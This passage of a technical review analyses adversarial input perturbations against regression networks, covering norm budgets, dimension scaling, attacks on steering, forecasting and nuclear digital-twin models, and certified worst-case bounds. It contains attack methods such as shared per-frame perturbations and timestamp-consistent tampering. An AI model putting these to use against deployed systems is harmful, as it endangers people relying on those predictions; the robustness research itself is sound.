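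Franceschi and colleagues also find that when the weight vector points in a random direction, the ratio grows like $\sqrt n$ for every norm except l1, where it grows like $\sqrt{2n\ln n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt n$ is about 390 and $\sqrt{2n\ln n}$ about 1,900. An engineer who tests an image network with random noise therefore learns very little about its worst case under any of the three norms, and least under l1.

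### The ranking depends on how the budgets are matched

Giving every norm the same budget is only one way of comparing them. With the gradient $(4,-2,2,-1)$, different budgets reverse the order:

| Norm | Budget | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| l2 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| l-infinity | 0.05 | 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 |

These budgets follow a rule that Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) propose in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*:

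$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_\infty\,n^{1/p} .$$

A perturbation that changes each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon_\infty$ has an lp norm of $n^{1/p}\varepsilon_\infty$. If we set each budget to this norm, four inputs and $\varepsilon_\infty=0.05$ give budgets of 0.1 for l2 and 0.2 for l1. With budgets matched this way, the l-infinity ball fits inside the l2 ball, which fits inside the l1 ball, whereas the order is reversed when all three budgets are equal. The strongest l1 attack is therefore at least as strong as the strongest l2 or l-infinity attack.

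For the flight network, an l1 budget of 0.2 corresponds to an l2 budget of 0.053 and an l-infinity budget of 0.014. If the output change is proportional to the budget, the l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks move the estimate by 0.0200, 0.0063 and 0.0031 respectively. The l-infinity attack is then less than a sixth as strong as the l1 attack, whereas it was more than twice as strong when both had a budget of 0.2.

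Both comparisons are valid, but neither ranks the norms in general. Finding the budgets at which the attacks are equally strong is more informative. To first order, an l1 budget of 0.124, an l2 budget of 0.1 and an l-infinity budget of 0.054 all move the flight network's estimate by 0.0118. On this network, the l1 attacker does more damage than the l-infinity attacker when the l1 budget is more than about 2.3 times the l-infinity budget. Whether a real attacker has such a budget depends on the sensors and databases involved.

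McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) matched budgets in this way in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*. Their networks predict how strongly a small region of the brain, called a voxel, responds when a person looks at a picture. Each network uses a ridge regression to predict these responses from the internal values of a pretrained image network with fixed weights. The researchers attacked each voxel's prediction in both directions and kept the larger change.

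Their l-infinity budget was 3/255, or three brightness levels. Over 150,528 pixel values, such a perturbation has an l2 norm of at most $\sqrt{150{,}528}\times3/255\approx4.6$, which they rounded up to an l2 budget of 5. The two attacks' effects on individual voxels had a correlation of 0.97 across all models, brain regions and people. The models' sensitivity ranking changed only slightly between the two attacks.

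A correlation of 0.97 would be just as high if one attack were always twice as strong as the other, so it doesn't show that the attacks were equally strong. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the l-infinity attack should have about 73% of the l2 attack's effect at these budgets. The shape of the gradient lowers the effect to 80%, and the rounding lowers it a little further. The same assumption would also explain the high correlation. When gradients are spread over many inputs in a similar way, their l1 and l2 norms are nearly proportional, so a voxel with a steep gradient in one norm also has one in the other. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found this proportionality in their image classifiers, regardless of how they trained them.

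McNeal and Ratan Murty also varied the budget. For ordinary networks, an l2 budget of 1 was enough to shift the predicted responses a great deal, and larger budgets shifted them further. Networks whose image part was trained on attacked images needed larger budgets for the same shift. Shuffled noise of the same size had very little effect. This fits the theory, since random l2 noise on 150,528 inputs should have about 0.2% of the attack's effect.

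### Does a network with more inputs suffer more?

Each extra input gives the attacker another value to change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first considered a single unit with $n$ inputs. Its weights are usually initialised with variance $1/n$, so that the spread of its output does not depend on $n$. A typical weight then has size $1/\sqrt n$. Under an l-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can change all $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ each, and the effects add up to an output change of about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$.

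They prove that the same scaling holds for deep ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture. Their theorems concern the scores of a classifier before they become a label. Those scores are real numbers, so the result applies equally to the outputs of a regression network with the same structure. For a fixed budget, it depends on the norm:

| Norm | Strength at a fixed budget | Smallest change that moves the output by a set amount |
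|---|---|---|
| l1 | shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ | grows like $\sqrt n$ |
| l2 | stays the same | stays the same |
| l-infinity | grows like $\sqrt n$ | shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ |

The l1 row leaves out a logarithmic factor. If the budgets follow the matching rule $\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_\infty n^{1/p}$, attack strength grows like $\sqrt n$ in all three norms.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derived the scaling in the last column by a different method and confirmed it by attacking networks with random weights. These included a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, a type that the theorems of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues don't cover.

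Results for random weights are weak evidence about trained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained image classifiers. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and kept the number of weights the same. The largest pictures have 64 times as many inputs as the originals, so the theory predicts that the l1 norm of the gradient will be eight times as large. With ordinary training, the l1 norm did grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$, and attacks became more successful, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed the same.

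Copying pixels adds no information to an image. A network could divide each weight equally among a pixel's copies, which would leave the l1 norm of the gradient, and so the strength of an l-infinity attack, unchanged. The growth in attack strength with $n$ therefore comes from how these networks are initialized and trained, rather than from the images. Training on attacked images weakened the dependence on $n$, and strong enough adversarial training removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

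Ribeiro and Schön found that, in linear regression, how attack strength changes with the budget and the norm depends on how the inputs are scaled. In one of their examples, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and each of $n$ inputs equals the target divided by $\sqrt n$, plus noise with a variance of $1/n$. The predictor gives every input a weight of $1/\sqrt n$. Its clean mean squared error is $1/n$, so accuracy improves with every added input, but an l-infinity attack with budget $\varepsilon$ moves the prediction by $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. With a budget of 0.1, the attack moves the prediction by one standard deviation of the target when there are 100 inputs and by ten when there are 10,000.

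But the inputs in this example shrink as $n$ grows. With 100 inputs, each has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a budget of 0.1 is 70% of a standard deviation. With 10,000 inputs, the same budget is about seven standard deviations, a change any sensor check would detect. If the inputs are standardised first, the l-infinity attack moves the prediction by $1.41\,\varepsilon$ for any $n$, and the l2 attack weakens as $n$ grows.

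Ribeiro and Schön point out that dividing all inputs by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the budget by it. For standardised, uncorrelated inputs, they study the model whose coefficients have the smallest l2 norm among those that fit the training data perfectly. Once there are far more inputs than records, adding inputs weakens the l2 attack on this model, while the l-infinity attack stays roughly as strong. The l-infinity result rests partly on a conjecture that their simulations support.

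The four data sets of Gupta and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the number of inputs. They have between 4 and 14 inputs, but they also differ in their targets, network sizes and amounts of data. A direct test would be to train regression networks on the same data with increasing numbers of inputs and attack them at standardised budgets.

An attacker may also be restricted to fewer dimensions than the input has. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confines perturbations to a fixed subspace of the input space and varies both its dimension and the budget. In the linear approximation, projecting the gradient onto a random subspace with $k$ of the $n$ dimensions keeps about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of its length. An l2 attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore keeps about 10% of the strength, and needs ten times the budget to achieve the same effect.

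### Larger budgets change the best direction

When a network is linear, the budget affects only the length of the best perturbation, not its direction. Under an l2 budget, that direction is the gradient or, with several outputs measured in l2, the Jacobian's top singular vector. If the best direction changes as the budget grows, the linear approximation no longer holds.

In the network with the extra hidden unit, the strongest attack changes direction as the l2 budget grows. Up to a budget of 0.027, it follows the gradient at the original input, so the cosine between the two is 1. Above that budget, it follows $(12,2,2,-1)$ and the cosine drops to 0.79. At a budget of 0.1, following the original gradient changes the output by only 0.78, while the strongest attack changes it by 1.04.

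Roth and colleagues also measured how closely perturbations align with the top singular vector of the Jacobian at the original picture, using ten-step attacks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Larger perturbations aligned less with this vector for every training method they tried. Networks trained on attacked pictures showed stronger alignment than ordinary ones, in line with their more linear behaviour.

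Their attacks maximised a classification loss rather than the size of the output change, so even a small perturbation would not necessarily match the top singular vector exactly. The decline with the budget is still good evidence that a single Jacobian becomes less accurate at larger distances. Nobody seems to have measured this decline for a regression network. Gupta and colleagues' flight results suggest that the effect would be slight on that data at budgets up to 0.2, but on the wine data it may already matter at 0.1.

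## How strong are these attacks on driving, forecasting and simulation networks?

The tabular networks of Gupta and colleagues have at most 14 inputs. A driving network takes tens of thousands of pixel values, a forecasting network takes about the last hundred values of a series, and a simulation network takes whole fields of temperature or flow. Researchers have greatly changed the outputs of all three with small input changes. But they measured those input changes in so many ways that a larger reported effect often reflects a larger allowed change or a different measure, rather than a stronger attack.

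### Steering angles in 2019

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* attacked a network that predicts a steering angle from one camera picture of 128 by 128 pixels. The attacker has white-box access and no fixed budget. For each of 100 pictures, the attacker minimises

$$\|e\|_2-c\,\big(T(x+e)-y\big)^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the recorded angle and $c=100$ sets how much extra error justifies a larger perturbation. The results varied greatly between pictures:

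| Percentile of the 100 pictures | l2 size of the perturbation | Factor by which the squared error grew |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.007 | 1.19 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 2.43 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 6.31 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 20.88 |

The attack increased the squared error by a factor of up to 69, the figure given in the paper's abstract, but the effect in degrees is modest. The data set divides all angles by 25, so the largest squared error before the attack, 0.002, is an error of 1.1 degrees, and the largest after it, 0.014, is an error of 3.0 degrees. The squared error could therefore grow 69-fold only on a picture where the network was originally within 0.4 degrees of the recorded angle.

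One example seems to contradict this. The attack moves a prediction from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, and the caption gives a squared error of 0.05 after the attack, well above the stated maximum. The caption is probably wrong. It gives a squared error of 0.0016 before the attack, which corresponds to an error of 1 degree. A shift of 2 degrees can raise that error to at most 3 degrees, which is a squared error of 0.014 on the scaled angles.

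The 100 pictures were also unusually easy for the network, perhaps because it had trained on them. Its mean squared error in cross-validation was 0.03, or about 4.3 degrees, which is larger than its error on even the worst attacked picture.

The perturbations were tiny. An l2 size of 0.57, spread evenly over the 49,152 values of a colour picture, changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. Rounding the picture to whole levels could undo much of this change.

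### One perturbation for a whole video

In *UniAda*, Zhang and colleagues look for a single perturbation that, when added to every frame of a driving video, makes the network both steer further right and accelerate more. They attack three networks with white-box access. CILR and CILRS were trained on 10 hours of expert driving in the Carla simulator. MotionTransformer was trained on real road videos, and it takes the apparent motion between frames as input as well as the picture.

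The attack clips every pixel change to 2 brightness levels for the simulated videos and 5 for the real ones, which is an l-infinity budget. The reference output is the clean prediction. For output $i$, the loss on one frame is

$$\frac1\beta\exp\Big(-\frac{d_i}{\beta}\big(T_i(x+e)-T_i(x)\big)\Big),$$

with $d_i=1$ to push the output up, $d_i=-1$ to push it down, and $\beta=2$. The attacker adds up this loss over all frames and both outputs and reduces it by gradient steps. Unlike the squared deviation, it has a useful gradient at $e=0$. It is also steepest for the frames that have moved least, so the search does not spend all its effort on frames that are already far off.

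The two outputs still compete for the same pixels, so the attack adjusts their weights as it runs, giving more weight to the output whose loss has fallen more slowly. On one simulated video, the acceleration rose first while the steering hardly moved. The weights then shifted towards steering and settled after about 600 steps.

| Network | Budget | Steering change | Acceleration change | Steering change, equal weights | Acceleration change, equal weights |
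|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 2 levels | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h | 22.2° | 21.9 km/h |
| CILR | 2 levels | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h | 22.6° | 17.4 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 5 levels | 3.54° | 11.0 km/h | 3.08° | 1.13 km/h |

Each figure is an average over seven videos. When deviation is measured from the clean prediction, the error before the attack is zero by definition, so the networks' ordinary errors are a better comparison. On validation data, the typical steering error was about 1 degree for the two simulator networks and about 3 degrees for MotionTransformer. The attack shifted the predictions of the first two by more than 20 times their ordinary error, and those of MotionTransformer by roughly its ordinary error, even with a larger perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MotionTransformer was less affected because they perturbed its image input but not its motion input.

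The networks output an acceleration command between 0 and 1, and the published acceleration figures fit a conversion in which the full range equals 46 km/h. The 22 km/h figure for the attack on CILRS is therefore a shift of nearly half the command's range, not a measured change in a car's speed.

### What the success thresholds add

An attack succeeds on a frame if the output moves in the intended direction by more than a threshold. A frame that moves the wrong way counts as a failure, and it also lowers the averages above. With the thresholds for steering at 3.5, 14, 21 and 28 degrees, and for acceleration at 4.6, 13.8, 23.0 and 32.2 km/h, the success rates were:

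| Network and output | Lowest threshold | Second | Third | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS, steering | 96.3% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 45.4% |
| CILRS, acceleration | 74.7% | 67.4% | 62.3% | 49.2% |
| CILR, steering | 90.5% | 75.3% | 62.2% | 45.1% |
| CILR, acceleration | 67.8% | 61.1% | 55.7% | 43.9% |
| MotionTransformer, steering | 33.5% | 12.3% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| MotionTransformer, acceleration | 83.7% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 0% |

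The attacks' effects varied widely between frames, which the averages don't show. On CILRS, the attack changed the acceleration by less than 4.6 km/h in about a quarter of the frames and by more than 32.2 km/h in almost half, so few frames were close to the average of 22.3 km/h. On MotionTransformer, it changed the angle by more than 28 degrees in 5.3% of the frames. These frames alone contribute at least 1.5 degrees to the average of 3.54, while two thirds of the frames didn't reach the lowest threshold.

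An iterative attack with a separate perturbation for each frame moved the steering of CILRS by only 16.6 degrees, and the fast gradient sign method moved it by 1.0 degree, compared with 29.2 degrees for the shared perturbation. The best per-frame attack is at least as strong, on average, as the best shared one, so both per-frame attacks must have fallen far short of the worst case. The 29.2 degrees may well fall short of it too. The fast gradient sign method did move the acceleration by 10.8 km/h, so its single gradient was probably dominated by that output rather than by steering.

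Zhang and colleagues fit their "universal" perturbation to the 15 to 66 frames of one video and test it on the same frames, so their results don't show whether it would work on the next minute of driving. The frames are also recorded in advance, so a wrong output never changes where the car goes.

### Two limits on a forecaster's history

A time-series foundation model is a network trained on a large and varied collection of series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from *UniAda*'s) tests attacks on six of these models, using eight data sets that include electricity use, road traffic, weather and births. Each model reads 128 past values.

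The attacker faces two limits at once:

$$\|e\|_0\le rL,\qquad \|e\|_\infty\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $L$ is the length of the history and $r$ is the share of readings that may change. An l-infinity limit alone would let the attacker falsify the entire history. A limit on the number of readings alone would allow a single absurd spike. With $r=0.25$, the attacker can change 32 of the 128 readings, each by at most $\varepsilon$.

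To first order, the strongest attack under both limits applies the sign rule to the readings whose gradient entries are largest in absolute value. For the gradient $(4,-2,2,-1)$ with $r=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this attack changes the first input and either the second or the third, which changes the output by 0.6. Zhang and colleagues by default change the most recent readings instead, because they found that the models are usually most sensitive there. If the inputs in the example were in order of time, their method would change the last two, and the output would change by only 0.3.

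They multiply $\varepsilon$ by the variance of the history to put different series on one scale. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because variance has squared units. If a load series has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, its variance is 4, so $\varepsilon=0.25$ allows a change of 1 megawatt, or half a standard deviation. In kilowatts, the variance is 4,000,000 and the same $\varepsilon$ allows a change of 500 standard deviations. Multiplying by the standard deviation would avoid the problem. The models still face the same budget on the same data set, so comparing models within a data set is safer than comparing data sets.

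The attacker has white-box access to four models and attacks them with 300 projected gradient steps. The other two, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, sort values into discrete bins, which blocks ordinary gradients, so the attacker can only query them. The future is unknown during the attack, so the attacker pushes the forecast away from the clean one. The published scores must instead measure error against the recorded future, because they are relative increases in error. The clean forecast has zero error against itself, and a relative increase from zero is undefined.

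The error metric is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true values. A forecast of zero at every step scores exactly 1. On the electricity data, averaged over 16 combinations of $r$ and $\varepsilon$ between 0.25 and 1, the errors were approximately:

| Model | Clean error | Gradient attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.27 | 7.6 | 0.66 |
| TimeMoE | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
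| UniTS | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Moirai | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Chronos | 0.28 | – | 0.29 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.34 | – | 0.52 |

(The attacked errors here are the clean error times one plus the published average relative increase.)

Under the gradient attack, TimesFM is far less accurate than a forecast of zero, although it was as accurate as any of the other three models on clean data. The attack raised its error by 15 to 49 times the clean error across the eight data sets. It raised the other models' errors by 4% to 163%. An average over all four models would therefore describe none of them well.

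TimeMoE is less robust than its result against the gradient attack suggests. The query attack did more damage to it on all eight data sets, and a white-box attacker can run both. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's design, in which a gate sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks, disrupts the gradients. UniTS held up better against both attacks, except that the gradient attack more than doubled its error on sales data.

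Attacks were stronger with longer histories. When the attacker could change half of the readings, lengthening the history from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. But this also let the attacker change 256 readings instead of 64, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a longer history.

The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong forecast, such as a mirrored or steadily drifting version of the clean one. On TimesFM, gradient attacks reduced the distance between the forecast and such a target by 58% to 80%. Changing only a section of the forecast was harder. On UniTS, the attacked forecasts ended up several times further from the target than the clean forecast.

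The negative scores in that last result show that the attack itself went wrong, perhaps by overshooting. The model's resistance alone can't explain them, because an attacker who leaves the input unchanged stays at the original distance and scores zero. Any search that keeps its best result would therefore score at least zero.

### One false value for each time stamp

A network that makes hourly forecasts from the last 96 hours of a series uses each reading in 96 consecutive inputs. An attack that treats these inputs as separate records will generally give the same reading a different false value each time. Someone tampering with the stored series would have to change past readings every hour to do this, which would be easy to notice.

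In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) require the attacker to use the same perturbation $p_t$ for a time stamp in every input that includes it. For 1,000 consecutive forecasts from a single series, the attacker then chooses 1,095 numbers instead of 96,000.

How much this weakens the attack depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a simple forecaster extends the latest trend, so that after readings $a$ and $b$ it predicts $2b-a$. The attacker can shift each reading by at most 1. To raise a single forecast, the attacker lowers $a$ and raises $b$, which adds 3 to the prediction. But $b$ is the earlier reading in the next input, where the attacker would want to lower it. If each reading must keep the same shift in every input, the average rise over a long series can't exceed 1, which the attacker reaches by raising every reading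 by 1.

If the attacker only wants large errors in either direction, the constraint does not weaken the attack in this example. Shifts that alternate between +1 and −1 move each prediction by 3, alternately up and down.

Su and colleagues compute the gradient for every input, add up the entries that belong to the same time stamp, and take a sign step along the sum. They repeat this ten times, with momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones. The attacker has white-box access and can change each value by up to 10% of itself, a relative version of an l-infinity budget. A reading of zero therefore can't change at all. The reference output is the recorded future. They attacked four networks with different architectures, and the averages were:

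| Data | Clean mean squared error | Under attack | Increase | Increase in root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 0.408 | 0.452 | 10.9% | about 5% |
| Electricity use | 0.204 | 0.256 | 25.7% | about 12% |
| Road traffic | 0.570 | 0.625 | 9.5% | about 5% |

iTransformer accounts for much of the increase in the middle row. Its error in forecasting electricity use rose by 55.6%, while the errors of the other three networks rose by 15% to 24%.

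Earlier attacks did worse under the same constraint, with best average increases of 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1% on the three data sets. They were at a disadvantage because Su and colleagues adapted them by picking one of the conflicting values at random for each time stamp. The comparison shows that combining the gradients helps, but it doesn't show how much the constraint weakens an attack.

An attacker who doesn't have the target network's weights can compute the perturbation on another network and apply it to the target. The average increase fell to 6.5%, 8.0% and 2.1% when perturbations were transferred this way.

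The attack is consistent over time, but the best value of $p_t$ depends on inputs that include later readings, and on the true values up to 96 steps beyond those inputs. An attacker who falsifies readings as they arrive knows neither, and would probably achieve less than these results show.

### Attacks in real time

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies real-time attacks on a small convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. The attacker has white-box access but sees only recent data, and must decide at each step whether to attack. Inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, and the attacker can shift them by 0.05 to 0.15. It attacks at about 10% of the steps, choosing those where the forecast has an unusually wide prediction interval. The paper calls these forecasts high-confidence, although a wide interval normally means the model is unsure.

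The paper's headline figure is an error up to 2.42 times as large as another attack causes, but it doesn't give the clean error. It also measures the error only at the attacked steps. These have wide intervals, which mark the steps that are hardest to forecast, so the error there would be high even without an attack.

The published figures suggest that this explains most of the difference. On one of the two data sets, tripling the budget of a one-step attack from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the selective attack's error only from 0.253 to 0.297, while the rival's rose from 0.117 to 0.237. Extrapolating linearly to a budget of zero gives errors of about 0.23 and 0.06. An attack that levels off could produce the same pattern. Measuring the clean error at the selected steps would distinguish between the two explanations.

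### Networks that replace a simulation

A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another. For example, it might take the temperature along the edge of a metal plate and return the temperature everywhere inside. On a computer, both functions are lists of values at grid points, so a neural operator is a regression network with many inputs and outputs. Engineers use neural operators because a numerical solver may need hours for a case that the network handles in a fraction of a second. A neural operator can also keep a digital twin, which is a running model of a real installation, up to date.

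*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* tested neural operators on heat and coolant flow in a nuclear plant, using gradient-free attacks. Changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the relative error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%.

Part of such a change could be correct, for instance if the coolant really enters the plant hotter. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* separates the network's error from the real physical change by also running the numerical solver $S$ on the perturbed input. The attacker maximises $\|T(x+e)-S(x+e)\|$, which measures only the disagreement between the network and the solver.

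This reference can lower or raise the measured effect. It raises the effect when a network doesn't respond to a real physical change, because that counts as an error, as with the flat model in the earlier example.

Every evaluation needs a solver run, so a 300-step attack needs about 300 runs per example. The attacker also needs the solver's derivatives to follow the gradient. The solver's solution, which serves as the reference, can be inaccurate if the perturbation jumps up and down between neighbouring grid points.

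### How the solver changes the reading of earlier results

The triangle inequality shows how much of a reported error the physics could explain:

$$\|T(x+e)-S(x+e)\|\;\ge\;\|T(x+e)-S(x)\|-\|S(x+e)-S(x)\| .$$

The 37% to 63% errors in the nuclear study may be measured against the solution for the original input. If so, and if the altered inputs would really change the temperature and flow by 5%, the network's own error is still at least 32%. A real change in the solution could explain the whole error only if altering under 1% of the inputs changed the solution by a third or more. That is unlikely if those inputs are single points on a long boundary, but possible if one of them sets the speed of the entire flow.

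For some equations, theory limits how much the true solution can change, so no solver is needed. In steady heat conduction with no heat source inside, the temperature change at any interior point never exceeds the largest change on the boundary. If an attacker shifts the boundary temperatures by at most 1 degree and the network's output moves by 10, at least 9 degrees of that change are error. Coolant flow is nonlinear and has no such simple limit.

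When an engineer uses the network to compare designs, the right reference is the solver's answer for the perturbed input, because that input is just another design. If someone falsifies a live sensor reading, the solution for the original input remains correct, so all of the same 37% to 63% would be error.

This distinction hardly affects the driving results, because a change of two brightness levels doesn't move the road, but it does affect the forecasting results. The recorded future is the right reference when past records have been falsified. If consumption really had been 10% higher yesterday, though, today's would probably differ too, and no solver can compute by how much. The increases that Su and colleagues report therefore apply to tampering with data, and are little evidence of how well the networks would forecast from unusual but genuine histories.

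### Which results can be compared?

Here are the main results side by side. For the studies with several models, the table gives one case or an average:

| Study and case | Access | Budget | Reference output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, worst picture | white-box | none; l2 size below 0.57 for 90% of pictures | recorded angle | 1.1° | 3.0° |
| Zhang and colleagues, CILRS steering | white-box | l-infinity, 2 of 255 levels | clean prediction | 0° by definition | 29.2° |
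| Zhang and colleagues, TimesFM on electricity | white-box | 25% to 100% of readings, each by up to ε times the variance | recorded future | 0.27 | about 7.6 |
| Su and colleagues, electricity use | white-box | 10% of each value, shared across inputs | recorded future | 0.204 (squared) | 0.256 (squared) |
| Nuclear digital twins | no gradients needed | under 1% of inputs | simulated solution | about 1.5% | 37% to 63% |

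Comparisons are safest within one study, where the data, budget and reference output stay the same. CILRS was somewhat easier to steer off course than CILR on the same videos with the same budget. MotionTransformer was tested on other videos with a larger budget, so comparing it with those two is less reliable. On the same series, TimesFM was far more vulnerable to gradient attacks than UniTS or Moirai.

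The two steering studies are harder to compare. On a 128 by 128 pixel image, a limit of two brightness levels allows an l2 size of up to 1.74, about three times the 0.57 in the table. The later study therefore allowed larger changes, and it also attacked networks trained in a simulator. MotionTransformer offers a closer comparison because it was trained on the same collection of road videos as the 2019 network. On three videos from that collection, the later attack shifted its steering angle by 8.2, 2.8 and 2.0 degrees, much closer to the 2019 shifts than to 29 degrees. The simulator-trained networks may be more fragile, but no experiment has attacked both kinds of network on the same images.

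In the two forecasting studies, which both use electricity data, errors grew by 12% with a shared perturbation and up to 28-fold without one. This difference doesn't show how much sharing the perturbation weakens an attack, because the studies' budgets differ by an unknown factor and they use different error metrics and networks. Measuring that effect would require running the same attack on the same networks with and without the shared perturbation.

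The nuclear result can't be compared directly with the others, because a limit on the number of altered inputs can't be converted into an l1, l2 or l-infinity budget without knowing how far each input moved. Its ratio of attacked to clean error ranges from 25 to 42, similar to the ratio for TimesFM. These ratios have no units, but they are larger when the clean error is small. If two networks both have 30% error after an attack, the one that started at 1% has a ratio of 30, and the one that started at 10% has a ratio of 3.

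## Can the worst-case output change be limited or proved?

An attack within the perturbation budget that moves a flight's estimated arrival by 10 minutes shows that the worst-case change is at least 10 minutes, but a better attack might move it by 20. A certificate is a proved upper limit on the change that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The worst case lies between the largest change an attack has produced and the smallest certified limit.

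Under an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the sign rule changed the output of the four-input network with the extra hidden unit by 1.1, and projected gradient ascent changed it by 1.5. Neither attack proves that 1.5 is the maximum.

### Limits from the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network, for input norm $p$ and output norm $q$, is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|T(x')-T(x)\|_q\le L\,\|x'-x\|_p$$

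holds for every pair of inputs. A perturbation within the budget therefore changes the output by at most $L\varepsilon$. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the fact that, with one output, $L$ is the largest dual norm that the gradient reaches anywhere. With several outputs, it is the largest operator norm of the Jacobian.

Finding the steepest point of a network is hard, but multiplying layer norms gives an upper limit on $L$ without any search. Take a two-layer network, $T(x)=W_2\max(0,W_1x+b_1)+b_2$. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so a perturbation $e$ changes the hidden layer by at most $\|W_1e\|_r$ in any norm $r$. The second layer then multiplies that change by at most its own operator norm:

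$$\|T(x+e)-T(x)\|_q\le\|W_2\|_{r\to q}\,\|W_1\|_{p\to r}\,\|e\|_p .$$

A deeper network adds one factor per layer.

The example network has three hidden units, with input weights $(1,-1,1,0)$, $(2,0,0,-1)$ and $(2,1,0,0)$ and output weights 2, 1 and 4. Suppose that at $x$ the units receive 1, 1 and −0.05, so the third is off. Under an l-infinity budget, the norm of the first layer is the largest row sum of absolute weights, which is 3, and the norm of the second is $2+1+4=7$. The product is 21, so a budget of 0.1 can change the output by at most 2.1. Using the same norm for the hidden layer as for the input gives:

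| Budget of 0.1 in | True maximum | Limit from the Lipschitz constant | Limit from layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| l2 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| l-infinity | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.10 |

The limits are too high for two reasons. The Lipschitz constant uses the gradient $(12,2,2,-1)$, which applies only once the third unit is on, and the perturbation uses part of its budget to switch that unit on. The layer product is also calculated as if one perturbation could move every hidden unit as far as possible. No perturbation can do this, because the first unit moves furthest when the second input falls and the third unit moves furthest when that input rises.

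Any norm $r$ can be used for the hidden layer, and some choices give a lower limit. For the l1 budget, measuring the hidden layer in l2 lowers the product from 20 to 13.7 and the limit from 2.00 to 1.37. But the overestimates multiply with depth, so if the bound for each of ten layers is 20% too high, the product is about six times too large. Weng and colleagues say such global limits are often very loose.

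### Local estimates

The limit on the output change depends only on the gradients at inputs the attacker can reach. With an l-infinity budget of 0.01, the third unit in the example can't switch on, so the gradient stays at $(4,-2,2,-1)$ and the exact limit is $0.01\times9=0.09$. Conversely, if a local Lipschitz constant $L$ holds throughout a ball around $x$, a perturbation that changes the output by $\theta$ must either have size at least $\theta/L$ or leave the ball.

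Weng and colleagues estimate the local Lipschitz constant by computing gradients at random points in the ball and using extreme value theory, the statistics of largest observations, to infer the maximum gradient norm. The method runs on large image classifiers, and its scores agreed well with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed.

This estimate can be badly wrong, however. In the earlier flat-region example with 100 averaged inputs, the gradient is zero at practically every random point, so the estimated limit is zero, even though raising all the inputs changes the output by 0.5.

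### Bounding the output range of a ReLU network

Bound propagation computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. In the example, an l-infinity budget of 0.1 moves each hidden unit's incoming value by up to 0.3. The first two units therefore output between 0.7 and 1.3, and the third outputs between 0 and 0.25. Combining these ranges using the output weights gives a network output between 2.1 and 4.9. The clean output is 3, so the output can fall by at most 0.9 and rise by at most 1.9. An l1 or l2 budget changes only the first step, where each unit's incoming value moves by up to $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of its weights.

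Intervals ignore the fact that the units share inputs. A tighter method keeps each unit as a linear function of the inputs for as long as possible. The first two units stay on throughout, so they are exactly linear. The third receives some value $z$ between −0.35 and 0.25, and on that range its output never exceeds the straight line joining the two ends:

$$\max(0,z)\le\frac{0.25}{0.6}\,(z+0.35).$$

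Replacing the unit with the line gives a linear upper limit on the whole network's output. The sign rule maximises this limit exactly, and the largest possible rise is now 1.57.

Exact search removes the remaining excess by treating the two states of the third unit separately. Each case is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. The largest rise is 0.8 with the unit off and 1.5 with it on, so the attack that reached 1.5 was optimal.

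Every unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Linear bounds shorten the search, because a case whose upper limit is below a change already found by an attack needs no further splitting. In 2018, Weng and colleagues considered exact methods plausible only for very small networks. Some regression networks are that small. The power plant network of Gupta and colleagues has 16 hidden units and therefore at most 65,536 cases. An exact search could find its worst-case output change at every test record, but Gupta and colleagues report only attacks.

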